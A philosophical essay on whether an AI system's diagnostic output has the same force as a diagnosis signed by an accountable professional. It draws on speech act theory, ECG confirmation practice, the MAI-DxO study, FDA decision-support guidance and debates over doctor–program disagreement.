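# Does an algorithm's diagnosis or decision mean the same as one signed by a responsible professional?

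## The question: same words, different acts

A professional judgment, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a court's ruling, ordinarily comes from someone with recognised authority who signs it and has to answer for it. Computer programs now produce statements in the same words, and in some tests they make fewer mistakes. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers therefore have to ask again whether this accountability is part of what makes a statement a judgment, or only a way of making judgments more reliable.

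Take the sentence "You have diabetic eye disease." Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and without treatment the damage can end in blindness. A woman with diabetes might meet the sentence in three places. A friend who has watched her squint at a menu says it over lunch. A program that has analysed a photograph of her retina displays it on a screen, before any clinician has looked. An ophthalmologist writes it in a report and signs. Suppose that the sentence is true every time. What she can do with it still differs, roughly like this in most health systems:

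| The patient wants to | Friend's remark | Software screen | Signed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim on insurance or benefits | No | Rarely; payers usually want a clinician's finding | Yes |
| complain | Only to the friend | To the maker or the clinic, as about a product | To the clinic, and to the body that licenses doctors |
| demand reasons | Yes, but the friend may shrug | The program may display a score or a marked image; nobody has yet made the finding | Yes, and the doctor has a duty to explain |
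| sue if it is wrong | In practice, no | Perhaps the maker, for a defective product, or a clinic that relied on it | The doctor or the employer, for negligence |
| get treatment | No, though she may book an appointment | Usually only after a clinician confirms | Yes |

The details vary by country, and regulators have authorised some programs whose results a clinic may act on without a clinician's review. But the columns differ a good deal, even though the sentence is the same in each.

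### Content and force

Philosophers of language standardly distinguish a statement's content from its force. Its content is what it says, regardless of who says it or why. Its force is what someone does in saying it, such as informing, warning, certifying, ruling or promising. The logician Gottlob Frege and the American philosopher C. S. Peirce both insisted on keeping the two apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Peirce's point was that people can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about the same proposition without changing it. Frege looked at conditionals. A nurse who says "If you have diabetic eye disease, don't put off the appointment" has said the whole of our sentence without claiming that the patient is ill.

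An utterance can also have no force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of someone who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining". If it happens to be raining outside, the speaker has said something true without asserting anything.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin turned these observations into a theory of speech acts, the actions that people perform by saying or writing something. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) separated three levels. The locutionary act is saying the words with their ordinary meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, and this is the level of force. "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or just a description of the scenery. The perlocutionary act is the effect on the audience, such as convincing or alarming them. Our three cases share nearly the same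 locutionary act, and they may share the perlocutionary act too, since a screen can frighten the patient as much as a letter from the hospital. The difference in the table is mostly in the illocutionary act.

Austin also listed six conditions for an act like marrying, betting or naming a ship to succeed. There must be an accepted procedure with a certain conventional effect, and the people and circumstances must be right for it. The participants must carry out the procedure correctly and completely. If the procedure presumes certain thoughts or intentions, the participants must have them, and they must act accordingly afterwards. A breach of any of the first four conditions is a misfire, and the act fails. For example, if a ship's purser conducts a wedding instead of the captain, the couple are still single. A breach of either of the last two is an abuse, in which the act takes effect but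 is hollow. Someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has still promised.

Austin's conditions distinguish some cases that look identical on paper. If an impostor signs the eye report, the report misfires even if every word in it is true, because the impostor lacks standing, the recognised authority to perform the act. If a licensed ophthalmologist signs without opening the images, the report is an abuse. It goes into the record and the insurer pays because of it, although the examination never took place. For the program's output, the first condition is already in question, because the output can count as a diagnosis only if there is an accepted procedure that gives it that effect. Austin's wording assumes that "certain persons" utter the words, but he was not thinking about machines, and his list by itself does not settle what procedures a community could adopt.

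A diagnosis states a fact, but statements can misfire, just as weddings can. Austin began with a sharp contrast between utterances that do something and statements that are true or false, then gave it up. If you say that there are fifty people in the next room when you have no way of knowing, Austin would "only regard you as guessing", because you are in no position to state it. The friend at lunch is in much the same position. She used the form of a statement but offered a guess, even if it turns out to be a good one.

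Many acts also need uptake, which means that the audience must recognize the utterance as the act the speaker intends. I haven't made a bet until someone accepts it, and I haven't warned you if you didn't hear me. Philosophers disagree about how far this requirement extends. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill says that the station is closed without noticing that Lisa has left the room. He has failed to tell her so, but it seems that he has still asserted it. By the same reasoning, a signed report that sits unread in the patient's inbox already states the finding, though the ophthalmologist has not yet told her about it.

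### Findings, powers and declarations

Professional judgments do not all have the same force, and Austin's classification of illocutionary acts helps to tell them apart. Two of his five classes matter most here. Verdictives are findings on a matter of fact or value. *Speech Acts* gives acquitting and diagnosing as the standard examples. Exercitives are exercises of power, rights or influence, such as appointing, voting, excommunicating or advising. The other three classes cover commitments such as promises, social behaviour such as apologies, and moves in an argument such as conceding a point.

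One document often contains both a finding and an exercise of power. When the ophthalmologist writes that the patient has the disease, that is a finding, which is right or wrong depending on the condition of the retina. When the same letter refers her for laser treatment or certifies her unfit to drive a bus, the doctor is using a power. Likewise, a criminal court finds the defendant guilty, which may be true or false, and then passes sentence. The sentence can be lawful or unlawful, harsh or lenient, but not true or false, because the judge is deciding the punishment rather than reporting one that already existed.

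The American philosopher John Searle thought that Austin had classified English verbs rather than the acts themselves, and in 1975 he proposed a different list. One of its classes is the declaration, in which saying something makes it so. When the right person says "You are fired", the job ends. Declarations depend heavily on the speaker's standing because they produce institutional facts, which exist only because a community recognises them. Someone with the right licence can declare a patient unfit to drive a bus, but cannot make the patient's retina diseased by declaring it so.

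Searle also noticed a mixed class. An umpire who calls a player out makes a factual claim, which the replay may refute, but the player is still out for the purposes of the game. A guilty verdict works the same way. Searle argues that institutions need such acts because disputes have to end at some point. A mistaken verdict therefore stays in force, though false, until someone with the authority sets it aside. Much of the difficulty about automated decisions concerns this mixed class, in which the factual claim can be judged for accuracy but the decision takes effect only if whoever makes it has the authority.

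### Answerability, liability and blame

"Accountability" covers at least three relations, and people often switch between them when arguing about machines. Answerability is the obligation to give one's reasons when asked, or to revise them. Liability is the obligation to pay or suffer a penalty if one's judgment proves wrong or careless. Blame is our response to people who have acted badly, and a person is open to it only if they could have been expected to do better. The three usually occur together, as when a doctor is negligent, but each can occur alone.

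A judge who decides a difficult appeal is answerable, but neither liable nor to blame if the decision is reversed on an arguable point. The judge has to publish reasons, which a higher court may criticize. If that court reverses the decision, the judge pays no damages, because the law gives judges immunity for their rulings, and nobody thinks the worse of the judge if the point was arguable. The company that insures an ophthalmologist is only liable. It must pay when the doctor overlooks haemorrhages in an image, but nobody asks it to explain the mistake, which was not its fault. A juror who votes to convict because he dislikes the defendant's face is only blameworthy. He has done something disgraceful, but jurors in England and the United States ordinarily owe nobody an explanation of their vote and pay nothing if the verdict is wrong.

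Unlike the other two, answerability affects the standing of the original statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Marina Sbisà, notes that one can apologise for a punch but not take it back, whereas one can withdraw a claim. An ophthalmologist who meets a good objection can withdraw a report and issue a corrected one, but paying damages would not withdraw the original.

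### Two views of accountability

On the constitutive view, an output is a judgment only if it has an accountable author. To judge is to commit oneself to defending a claim, and to withdrawing it if the defence fails. Without a person who makes that commitment, an output is something like a thermometer reading. A thermometer measures temperature better than a hand on the forehead, but on this view measuring is a different act from judging, much as the purser's wedding is invalid however well he reads the service.

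On the instrumental view, accountability matters only for its effects. The threat of a lawsuit makes people careful, licensing keeps out the incompetent, and liability ensures that victims are compensated. A patient needs only a correct and timely diagnosis. A signature is valuable as evidence that somebody took care, and the patient would lose nothing if another arrangement provided the same care and compensation.

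Jurors are a problem for the constitutive view, because a jury's verdict seems to be a clear case of a judgment, yet jurors neither give reasons nor face penalties for errors. A defender can answer that the court as a whole remains answerable through appeals, but then has to say how far accountability can move from the person who decides before the decision no longer counts as a judgment. The instrumental view has trouble with people who want an explanation from whoever decided their case even when no explanation could change the result. Its defenders can count satisfying that wish as one more effect. Their critics will reply that people want the explanation because someone already owes it to them.

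If machines become more accurate than professionals, then on the instrumental view the signature will lose value as the gap grows. Past some point, a doctor who overrules the program does more harm than good, and a rule requiring the doctor's signature is worth keeping only if it helps in another way, such as by catching the program's rarer but stranger errors. Audits and product insurance could serve the signature's other purposes. On the constitutive view, greater accuracy will yield better evidence but no new judgments. Unless somebody adopted the program's output and answered for it, patients would have excellent information but no diagnosis.

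In practice the two camps could agree on much. A believer in the constitutive view can want every clinic to use the better program, provided that a person vouches for the result, meaning that he or she takes responsibility for it without having produced it. A believer in the instrumental view can favour strict liability for the maker. They disagree about a case with every practical benefit in place: the program is accurate, auditors check it, a fund compensates anyone it harms, and no one answers for any particular result. The believer in the instrumental view says that nothing is missing, while the believer in the constitutive view says that the result still needs a person to answer for it. A person can also hold the constitutive view of prison sentences and the instrumental view of diagnoses from retinal scans.

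### Machines that diagnose better than doctors

The supposition about accuracy has partly come true. On October 22, 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency department admissions. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83.2% of the journal cases, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, and on 80.3% of the more typical emergency cases, against 46.8%. Without references, the physicians scored 22% on the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

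The contest was harder than a multiple-choice exam. Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned each journal case into a simulated encounter (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025 preprint). The doctor or the program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis. A second AI model holds the case file and releases a finding only on request. If the file lacks a result, this model makes up a plausible one, because answering "not available" would reveal which lines of inquiry led nowhere. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly problematic and found none that leaked the diagnosis. A third model grades the final diagnosis and counts it as correct if treatment would be largely the same as for the true one.

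MAI-DxO is one language model that plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, the second picks tests that would distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

These margins are large, but the patients were simulated and the physicians were generalists working alone. Many of the journal cases are of a kind that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist, and EconoTimes notes that the comparison included no specialist teams and measured no patient outcomes. The doctors' answers also had no more medical force than the program's, since nobody received treatment based on them and nobody could sue. The study compared the accuracy of the answers with accountability removed on both sides. If accountability does make doctors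 more careful, as the instrumental view supposes, their scores may understate how well they do with real patients.

A trial planned at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will be closer to practice. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the first task will be triage in the emergency department's waiting rooms.

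## A computer reading and a doctor's diagnosis

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, traces the heart's electrical activity using electrodes on the chest and limbs. For decades the machines that record ECGs have also interpreted them. Seconds after the recording ends, a few lines of text appear above the tracing, such as "Sinus rhythm. Inferior infarct, age undetermined", which means a normal rhythm and signs that a heart attack damaged the lower wall of the heart at an unknown time. The page is often also marked "Unconfirmed".

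According to *MAC 5000 System*, the manual for one of GE's ECG machines, a report carries the word "Unconfirmed" until a physician has confirmed it. Editing the interpretation counts as confirming it, so the machine first requires an "overreader password", an overreader being someone who reads a tracing after the computer has. The password is a rough check that the person has the standing to confirm a report. Hospital record systems work similarly. According to *ECG, Holter and Stress Testing*, a guide for doctors at the Ontario hospital group Niagara Health, the interpretation box opens with the machine's text already in it, and the signature line usually reads "Unconfirmed Report". If an emergency doctor has given a preliminary reading, the line shows "Transcribed by" and a name instead. A cardiologist then issues the final version. According to Northern Light Health's *ECG Management Cardiologist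 Workflow* (2025), its cardiologists can open ECGs one patient at a time or read many in a batch.

Doctors usually leave the computer's ECG reading unchanged. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the machine's text with the physician's final text for 159,630 ECGs from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The two texts matched word for word in 109,741 cases (69%). Physicians altered 42% of reports in 2011–12 but 18% in 2023, when the hospital was using newer versions of the program. The sample excludes doctors who altered nearly every report, and half of it comes from eight very busy readers, so the figures could differ at other hospitals.

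Some of the edits were important. Physicians deleted "anterior infarct" from 45% of the reports that contained it, removing a heart attack that they didn't believe had happened. They also more than quadrupled the number of reports that mentioned a ventricular pacemaker. The unchanged reports are harder to interpret, because the doctor may have studied the tracing and agreed with the machine, or may have signed without studying it. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 25% of their reports, compared with 42% for those with 16 to 23 years, and presumably the machine was not more accurate for the less experienced group.

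### What confirmation changes

Suppose a cardiologist studies the tracing, agrees with the computer's reading and signs it without changing a word. The content is the same, but the finding is now more likely to be true because a second reader with different weaknesses has checked it. The instrumental view can easily explain why patients should want this added evidence.

A named person also now asserts that the patient has had a heart attack. Anyone who doubts the diagnosis can ask that person to explain it, and he or she can withdraw it. If the reading was careless, the patient can sue for negligence. An anaesthetist preparing the patient for surgery can cite the report as the cardiologist's finding, and in the United States the cardiologist can bill for an interpretation.

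A cardiologist who signs without looking, like the ophthalmologist who never opened the images, still brings about all of these changes, but doesn't make the finding any more likely to be true. Confirming a finding therefore means both checking and authorising it, and a signature proves only that someone has authorised it.

An unconfirmed printout still serves as a warning, which can be urgent even though it isn't anyone's finding. An emergency doctor who sees a heart attack warning at three in the morning looks at the tracing and starts treatment without waiting for the cardiologist's confirmation at nine.

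A cardiology review, *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms* (2017), called confirmation by an experienced reader essential. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports that most writers on the subject agree, partly because the computer cannot take the patient's clinical condition into account. But it also mentions a minority who would have physicians review only the ECGs that the machine classifies as abnormal. Under that policy, "Normal ECG" would go into the record as final although no doctor had judged the heart to be normal. The paper's objection is that more errors would go undetected, but someone who holds the constitutive view would object even if none did.

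### Diagnosis as an institutional fact

In *The Institutional Status of Medical and Psychiatric Diagnoses*, the philosopher Richard Hassall draws on Austin and Searle to explain what a doctor adds. His argument has three steps.

A doctor who announces a diagnosis performs a speech act. The doctor describes the illness, but also intends the patient and the rest of the health system to accept that something important has been established and that consequences should follow. In Austin's terms, giving the diagnosis is an illocutionary act, and affecting everyone who hears of it is a perlocutionary one.

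The second step requires the relevant specialist to give the diagnosis in an appropriate medical setting, after following the proper diagnostic process for the illness. When these conditions hold, the announcement creates an institutional fact. Searle's formula for such facts is "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper counts as twenty dollars in the United States, and a doctor's words count as the patient's diagnosis within the health system. A neighbour who correctly guesses that you have an overactive thyroid has said something true, but the health system doesn't count the guess as a diagnosis.

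In the third step, Hassall applies Searle's test of whether the supposed fact carries rights, duties or authorisations. A diagnosis often does. It may entitle a patient to welfare benefits, and the patient may have to declare it when applying for insurance. For notifiable infectious diseases, it can bring legally enforceable restrictions on what the patient does. In psychiatry, it may be one of the grounds for detaining someone in hospital against their will.

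Sociologists noticed these effects long before philosophers applied speech act theory to them. In 1951 the American sociologist Talcott Parsons described a "sick role" with two privileges and two duties. Other people excuse the sick from their ordinary obligations and do not blame them for being ill. In return, the sick must want to get well, and must seek competent help and cooperate with it. A diagnosis is the usual way into the role. *Inaudible and invisible*, a paper about pain, calls the diagnostic label "a technology of recognition", since it turns someone who complains into someone recognised as genuinely ill, with a claim on care. Patients whose pain fits no category can spend years without that recognition. Hassall also cites the sociologist Annemarie Jutel on a less welcome effect, that diagnoses authorise doctors to exercise social control.

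Maung's *The Functions of Diagnoses in Medicine and Psychiatry* lists six functions: diagnoses aid communication, explain symptoms, inform predictions, guide treatment, legitimise sickness and authorise access to resources. An accurate program could take over most of the explaining and predicting without anyone's permission, but it could legitimise a patient's absence from work only if employers and benefit offices agreed to accept its diagnoses.

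Doctors know their words have these consequences, and they write accordingly. *Legitimizing incapacity*, a study of Norwegian sickness certificates, found that doctors expressed great certainty about diagnoses and limitations ("Deep depression") and much less about recovery or what work the patient could still do. The study interprets this wording as a case for sustained support. Such a certificate is partly a finding and partly advocacy, and a more accurate measurement of the patient's mood would replace only the finding.

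### Mistaken diagnoses

A wrong diagnosis has the same institutional status as a correct one, because none of the conditions for that status requires the diagnosis to be true. If a neurologist follows the proper procedure but wrongly concludes that a man has epilepsy, the man still has to stop driving, his travel insurance costs more and a pharmacist gives him pills every month. If another neurologist corrects the error, the duties lapse, but he will still have been diagnosed with epilepsy.

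The case resembles the umpire's mistaken call, except that disputes in a game have to end, whereas medicine is supposed to keep revising its findings. Yet Hassall notes that patients can find it difficult to challenge a diagnosis. Smit and Buekens (2023) give a general reason to expect this. Institutions limit how anyone may revise their judgments, so the facts they recognise will almost inevitably differ from those that the best methods of inquiry would identify.

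The epilepsy example also shows that Hassall's argument applies to the diagnosis and not the disease, since the doctor creates only the fact that the man has been diagnosed. Studies that compare the accuracy of doctors and programs measure how well each identifies the disease, so they cannot establish which of the two has the power to diagnose.

### A person or a procedure?

Hassall's conditions refer to a specialist, but the test of rights and duties does not. A community can attach rights and duties to almost anything. A twenty-dollar bill, for example, counts as money without anyone inspecting it and judging it to be money. The question is whether a diagnosis needs a person behind it or whether an authorised procedure is enough.

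Laboratory practice suggests that a procedure is often enough. Many hospital laboratories let software release a routine result, such as a potassium level, if it falls within limits approved by the laboratory's director. The director is responsible for the limits, but no one reviews the individual patient's result before it enters the record, and doctors base treatment on it. Results can also have legal effects. English regulations of 2010 require doctors to report patients they suspect of having a notifiable disease, and require laboratory operators, which may be companies, to report certain microbes that their laboratories identify.

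The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger example. From September 2020, people in England had to stay at home if the Test and Trace service notified them of a positive test, or risk a fine starting at £1,000. Most of them never saw a doctor about it. Under the same rules, people had a legal duty to isolate if a contact tracer told them they had been close to an infected person, but the same alert from the service's phone app was only advice. The reason was practical, since the app did not know who its users were and nobody could have enforced the duty, so the difference gives little support to the constitutive view.

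Other documents must be issued by a person. British employees can certify their own sickness for the first seven days. After that the employer may ask for a "fit note", which for years only a doctor could sign. In 2022 the government dropped the requirement for an ink signature, and then allowed nurses, occupational therapists, pharmacists and physiotherapists to issue the notes as well. Governments can evidently change who holds this power by regulation, but the new issuers are all registered professionals who can lose their registration for dishonesty.

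Compulsory detention is the strictest case. Detaining a patient for treatment under England's Mental Health Act ordinarily requires recommendations from two doctors who have "personally examined" the patient. During the pandemic, an NHS trust asked the High Court whether a video examination would satisfy the Act. In 2021 the court ruled that it would not, because the doctor had to be physically present.

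Detention needs a doctor, while isolation needs only a swab test. Discretion explains this difference better than the seriousness of the consequence does, because both take away liberty. Ministers had already decided what would happen to people who tested positive, and the laboratory only had to identify them. No rule settles in advance which psychiatric patients belong in hospital, so somebody has to weigh each case, and the law requires that person to be identified. On this reading, Hassall's argument shows that a diagnosis needs recognised authority, but not whether that authority must belong to someone answerable. Legislators have decided that question differently for different acts.

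### Software that advises

The question does not arise for most medical AI because it is decision support, software that advises a doctor, who makes the diagnosis.

American law regulates some decision support and leaves the rest alone. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some of this software from the legal category of medical devices, and so from the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency set out its current reading of the Act in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on January 6 and replaced with a new version on January 29. To escape regulation as a device, software has to meet four criteria:

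1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG waveform.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, and so not to rely primarily on it.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the program works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data. A doctor can then compare the patients in the program's data with her own and notice, for example, that the program wasn't given a recent blood test.

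The FDA also considers the fourth criterion unmet when a decision is urgent, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It expects time pressure to worsen automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against certain programs that estimate the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests, but a program that predicts the same trouble within 24 hours remains a regulated device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA used to treat urgency under the third criterion, and that moving it made little practical difference. The agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

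The reasoning behind the test is largely practical. If a doctor can check the software's advice, the doctor is the safeguard, and doctors are already subject to licensing and negligence law. If the doctor can't, the product has to be safe by itself, and its maker answers to the FDA. The test's weakness is that it depends on whether a doctor can check the advice, not on whether the doctor does. A program doesn't become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. Insurers' bulk refusals raise more sharply the question of whether such approvals count as decisions at all.

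The ECG machine fails the first criterion because it analyses a waveform, so it is a device however well its output is explained. But the FDA's list of medical information that unregulated software may use includes ECG reports annotated by a clinician, for example with "the patient shows signs of Atrial Fibrillation". A treatment-planning program can therefore start from the clinician's sentence and stay outside the device rules, but it becomes a device if it derives the same sentence from the tracing. The list also includes laboratory results and summaries of what legally marketed detection software has marked on a scan, so here too an authorised procedure can sometimes take the place of a person.

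### When the doctor and the program disagree

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, ethicists at RWTH Aachen University, ask whether a program could take over second opinions from doctors. They begin with how second opinions work between people. A patient may ask for one, the treating physician may ask a colleague, or a rule may require it, as in German breast cancer screening. In each case the second doctor is supposed to take as much care as the first, so the two are epistemic peers, meaning they are equally well placed to judge the evidence. On the view Kempt and Nagel adopt, each doctor should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own and become less confident if they differ. The doctors then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they order another test.

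In their view, an AI program cannot take part in that exchange, because it finds correlations in its training data and neither offers reasons nor responds to them. Techniques for explaining AI can show which features of an image most affected the result, but the physician has to infer a medical reason from them, using her own assumptions. A conflict between the physician and the program is therefore not a disagreement between peers.

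This leaves the physician in charge worse off than a disagreement with a colleague would. She is still responsible for the final diagnosis and must not simply ignore an accurate program, but she can't argue with it either. If she follows it, she adopts a conclusion she can't confirm, and if she rejects it, she may be unable to say where it went wrong. Kempt and Nagel conclude that the burden of proof shifts to her. They propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician must give an opinion only if the program contradicts the first.

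Kempt and Nagel support the rule with a story about a doctor who asks a trusted colleague for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before they can talk. Kempt and Nagel think the first doctor may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. I doubt hospitals see it that way. A dead radiologist's signed reports stay in the record, and other doctors go on using them. They can no longer ask her what she saw, which matters most when they suspect a mistake.

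One reply is that accuracy should settle the matter. We take drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and we deal with the rare disasters through testing and compensation. Kempt and Nagel answer that people can use a track record to choose a side in a disagreement without resolving it. They also argue that if physicians stopped making their own diagnoses, nobody would be responsible for the mistakes. Someone who holds the instrumental view can accept both points and still prefer the arrangement that injures fewer patients.

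Their claim about reasons also fits current programs less well. They had in mind programs that find patterns in data and return a result. Current language models give reasons in words and may change a diagnosis when a doctor objects, and MAI-DxO assigns one member of its simulated panel to argue against the leading diagnosis. The stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, but a doctor can check them against the patient's chart, as she would a colleague's. This weakens the argument from opacity but not the argument from responsibility, since a program still cannot be struck off or sued, however good its reasons are.

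Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, criticize the other half of the rule, arguing that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Two experts may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can tell whether they really agree only by comparing their reasons. If an opaque program makes that comparison impossible, consistency requires another human opinion in every case, and the program saves no time. Jongsma and Sand count this as a possible reason to reject the rule.

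How much evidence a doctor's agreement with a program provides depends on whether she reached her conclusion separately. Suppose that each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so when they agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. Their agreement is then excellent evidence, even if nobody compares their reasons. But if the doctor copies the program, they always agree and are right only 90% of the time.

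Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, recognize the danger that a physician might let the program go first and then construct a diagnosis to match. They suggest software that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already entered, along with an appeal to professional ethics. In ordinary ECG practice, by contrast, the machine's reading is already filled in when the cardiologist opens the file, so a high rate of unchanged reports is weak evidence that the cardiologist and the machine reached the same reading independently.

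Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that any single rule can settle disagreements between a doctor and a program. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The patient has had bad experiences with these drugs and is afraid of bleeding. Always deferring to the program would ignore what the doctor has learned from talking to the patient, while always overruling it would discard information from thousands of similar cases. Asking another physician takes time, which is short when there is a clot in the lung, and may only add a third proposal.

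Pozzi and colleagues also complain that people exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI. That complaint is harder to sustain after MAI-DxO's results, but their example doesn't depend on it. Both sides accept that there is a clot but differ over how much risk of bleeding is worth taking to treat it, which is partly the patient's decision. Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the program had suggested at first. She would then have to explain her choice to the patient, and saying that the program recommended something similar would explain little.

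## A photograph and a person's word: what telling adds to evidence

Dr. Parker owes her patient an explanation partly because she told the patient what to do. If the patient had seen the same plan in notes on her desk, the patient would have learned the same information, but Dr. Parker would not have given her word for it. Philosophers studied this difference between telling people things and letting them find out long before software produced diagnoses. They still disagree about whether a person's word gives the listener another reason to believe a claim, or only someone to hold responsible if it is wrong.

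### Showing and telling

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning in *Meaning* (1957). His example of natural meaning was "Those spots mean measles", which is false if the patient doesn't have measles. His example of nonnatural meaning was "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full", which can be true even if the conductor miscounted and the bus has room. The conductor also meant something by ringing, whereas nobody means anything by a rash. In these terms, an ECG tracing has natural meaning and a cardiologist's report has nonnatural meaning.

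Nonnatural meaning requires more than an intention to make someone believe something. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene intends the detective to believe that the other man did it, but he has not told the detective anything. Grice therefore added that the audience must be meant to see the intention, but that still isn't enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a platter, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and he presumably intends her to realise that he intends it, yet he hasn't told her so. The same is true of a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, and of a father who leaves the china his daughter broke lying out for his wife to find.

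Grice identified what telling adds to evidence by comparing two ways of revealing an affair. A man can show Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X, or show him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing will do so only if he thinks the man means to inform him, since otherwise it might be a doodle. On Grice's account, to mean something is to intend to produce a belief, or some other effect, through the audience's recognition of that intention. The recognition must also give the audience a reason, not just cause the effect. If a man automatically blushed whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was meant to make him blush, the grunt still wouldn't mean anything.

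The photograph supports the suspicion because of how cameras work, so, at least in 1957, it was equally good evidence whether it came from an honest man or a liar. The drawing supports the suspicion only as far as Mr. X can rely on the man who drew it. Likewise, an ophthalmologist who hands a patient an image of her retina has shown her the haemorrhages, but if she can't read such images, she learns of the disease only when the doctor tells her.

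Grice's formula is too strict, because you can tell people things you are sure they won't believe, such as that they are fools. It also covers the speaker's intentions but not any obligation to the audience, and this omission matters more for accountability.

### Predicting and promising

Someone who makes a promise owes something because of what he has said. When a man tells a woman "I'll drive you to the hospital on Thursday", he may be making a promise, or he may be predicting it because he knows he always ends up driving. Either way, she has some reason to expect a lift. If he goes fishing instead, a prediction would have been mistaken, but a promise would have been broken, and he would owe her an apology or another way of getting there. She could also release him from a promise, whereas a prediction gives her nothing to release him from.

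Courts sometimes have to decide whether a doctor has given an opinion or made a promise. In *Hawkins v. McGee*, a 1929 case that American law students still read, a surgeon operated on a boy's scarred hand, and the result was bad. The surgeon had made two statements about the future that turned out to be wrong. New Hampshire's highest court treated his estimate that the boy would spend three or four days in hospital as a mere opinion, but held that a jury could take his guarantee of a perfect hand as a promise. If it did, the damages would depend on the gap between the hand the surgeon had promised and the hand the boy got.

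Austin thought that claiming to know something resembles making a promise. In a 1946 passage quoted in Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), he says that if you promise me something, I can rely on it in making promises to others. Similarly, if you tell me that you know something, I am entitled to say that I know it too, at second hand. If you spoke lightly, you may be responsible for the trouble that follows. Hinchman admits that this is puzzling, since I may have no idea how you know, and it is unclear why your saying so should entitle me to anything.

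### Taking someone's word

The assurance view holds that when people tell us something, they take responsibility for its truth, and so give us a reason to believe it that differs in kind from evidence. The philosopher Angus Ross argued for this view in 1986, describing what the speaker offers as a guarantee. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, developed Ross's idea into the version that most later writers discuss.

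If you watch a friend get up from the couch and head for the fridge, obviously wanting another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. Peter Graham's review of Moran's 2018 book *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contrasts this with her telling you "There's beer in the fridge". On Moran's view, when she tells you, she intends you to gain a reason to believe her. She openly and freely takes responsibility for the truth of your belief, which gives you a right to complain if she can't back it up. Your recognition that she has taken this responsibility is part of what gives you the reason.

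Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. If a woman tells a man that it's noon and he treats her remark as no reason to think so, she is entitled to feel slighted, unless he doubts only her watch. A man who merely overheard her telling someone else could ignore the remark without slighting her. Telling also exposes the speaker to demands for justification. In another of Hinchman's examples, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but dreads the row that will follow if he tells her. So he muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of her remarks seemed a bit cruel. If this works, she gets the information, but she can't demand that he justify an accusation, because he hasn't made one to her. People withhold the invitation openly when they say "Don't take my word for it" and name a book.

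In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel regards our practice of referring challenges to the person who told us something as a key argument for the assurance view. Suppose Frost tells you that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If Macy challenges you to show it, you can answer that Frost told you instead of searching the shelves, and Macy's challenge then goes to Frost. If you had inferred this from a gap on the shelf, you would have to defend the inference yourself.

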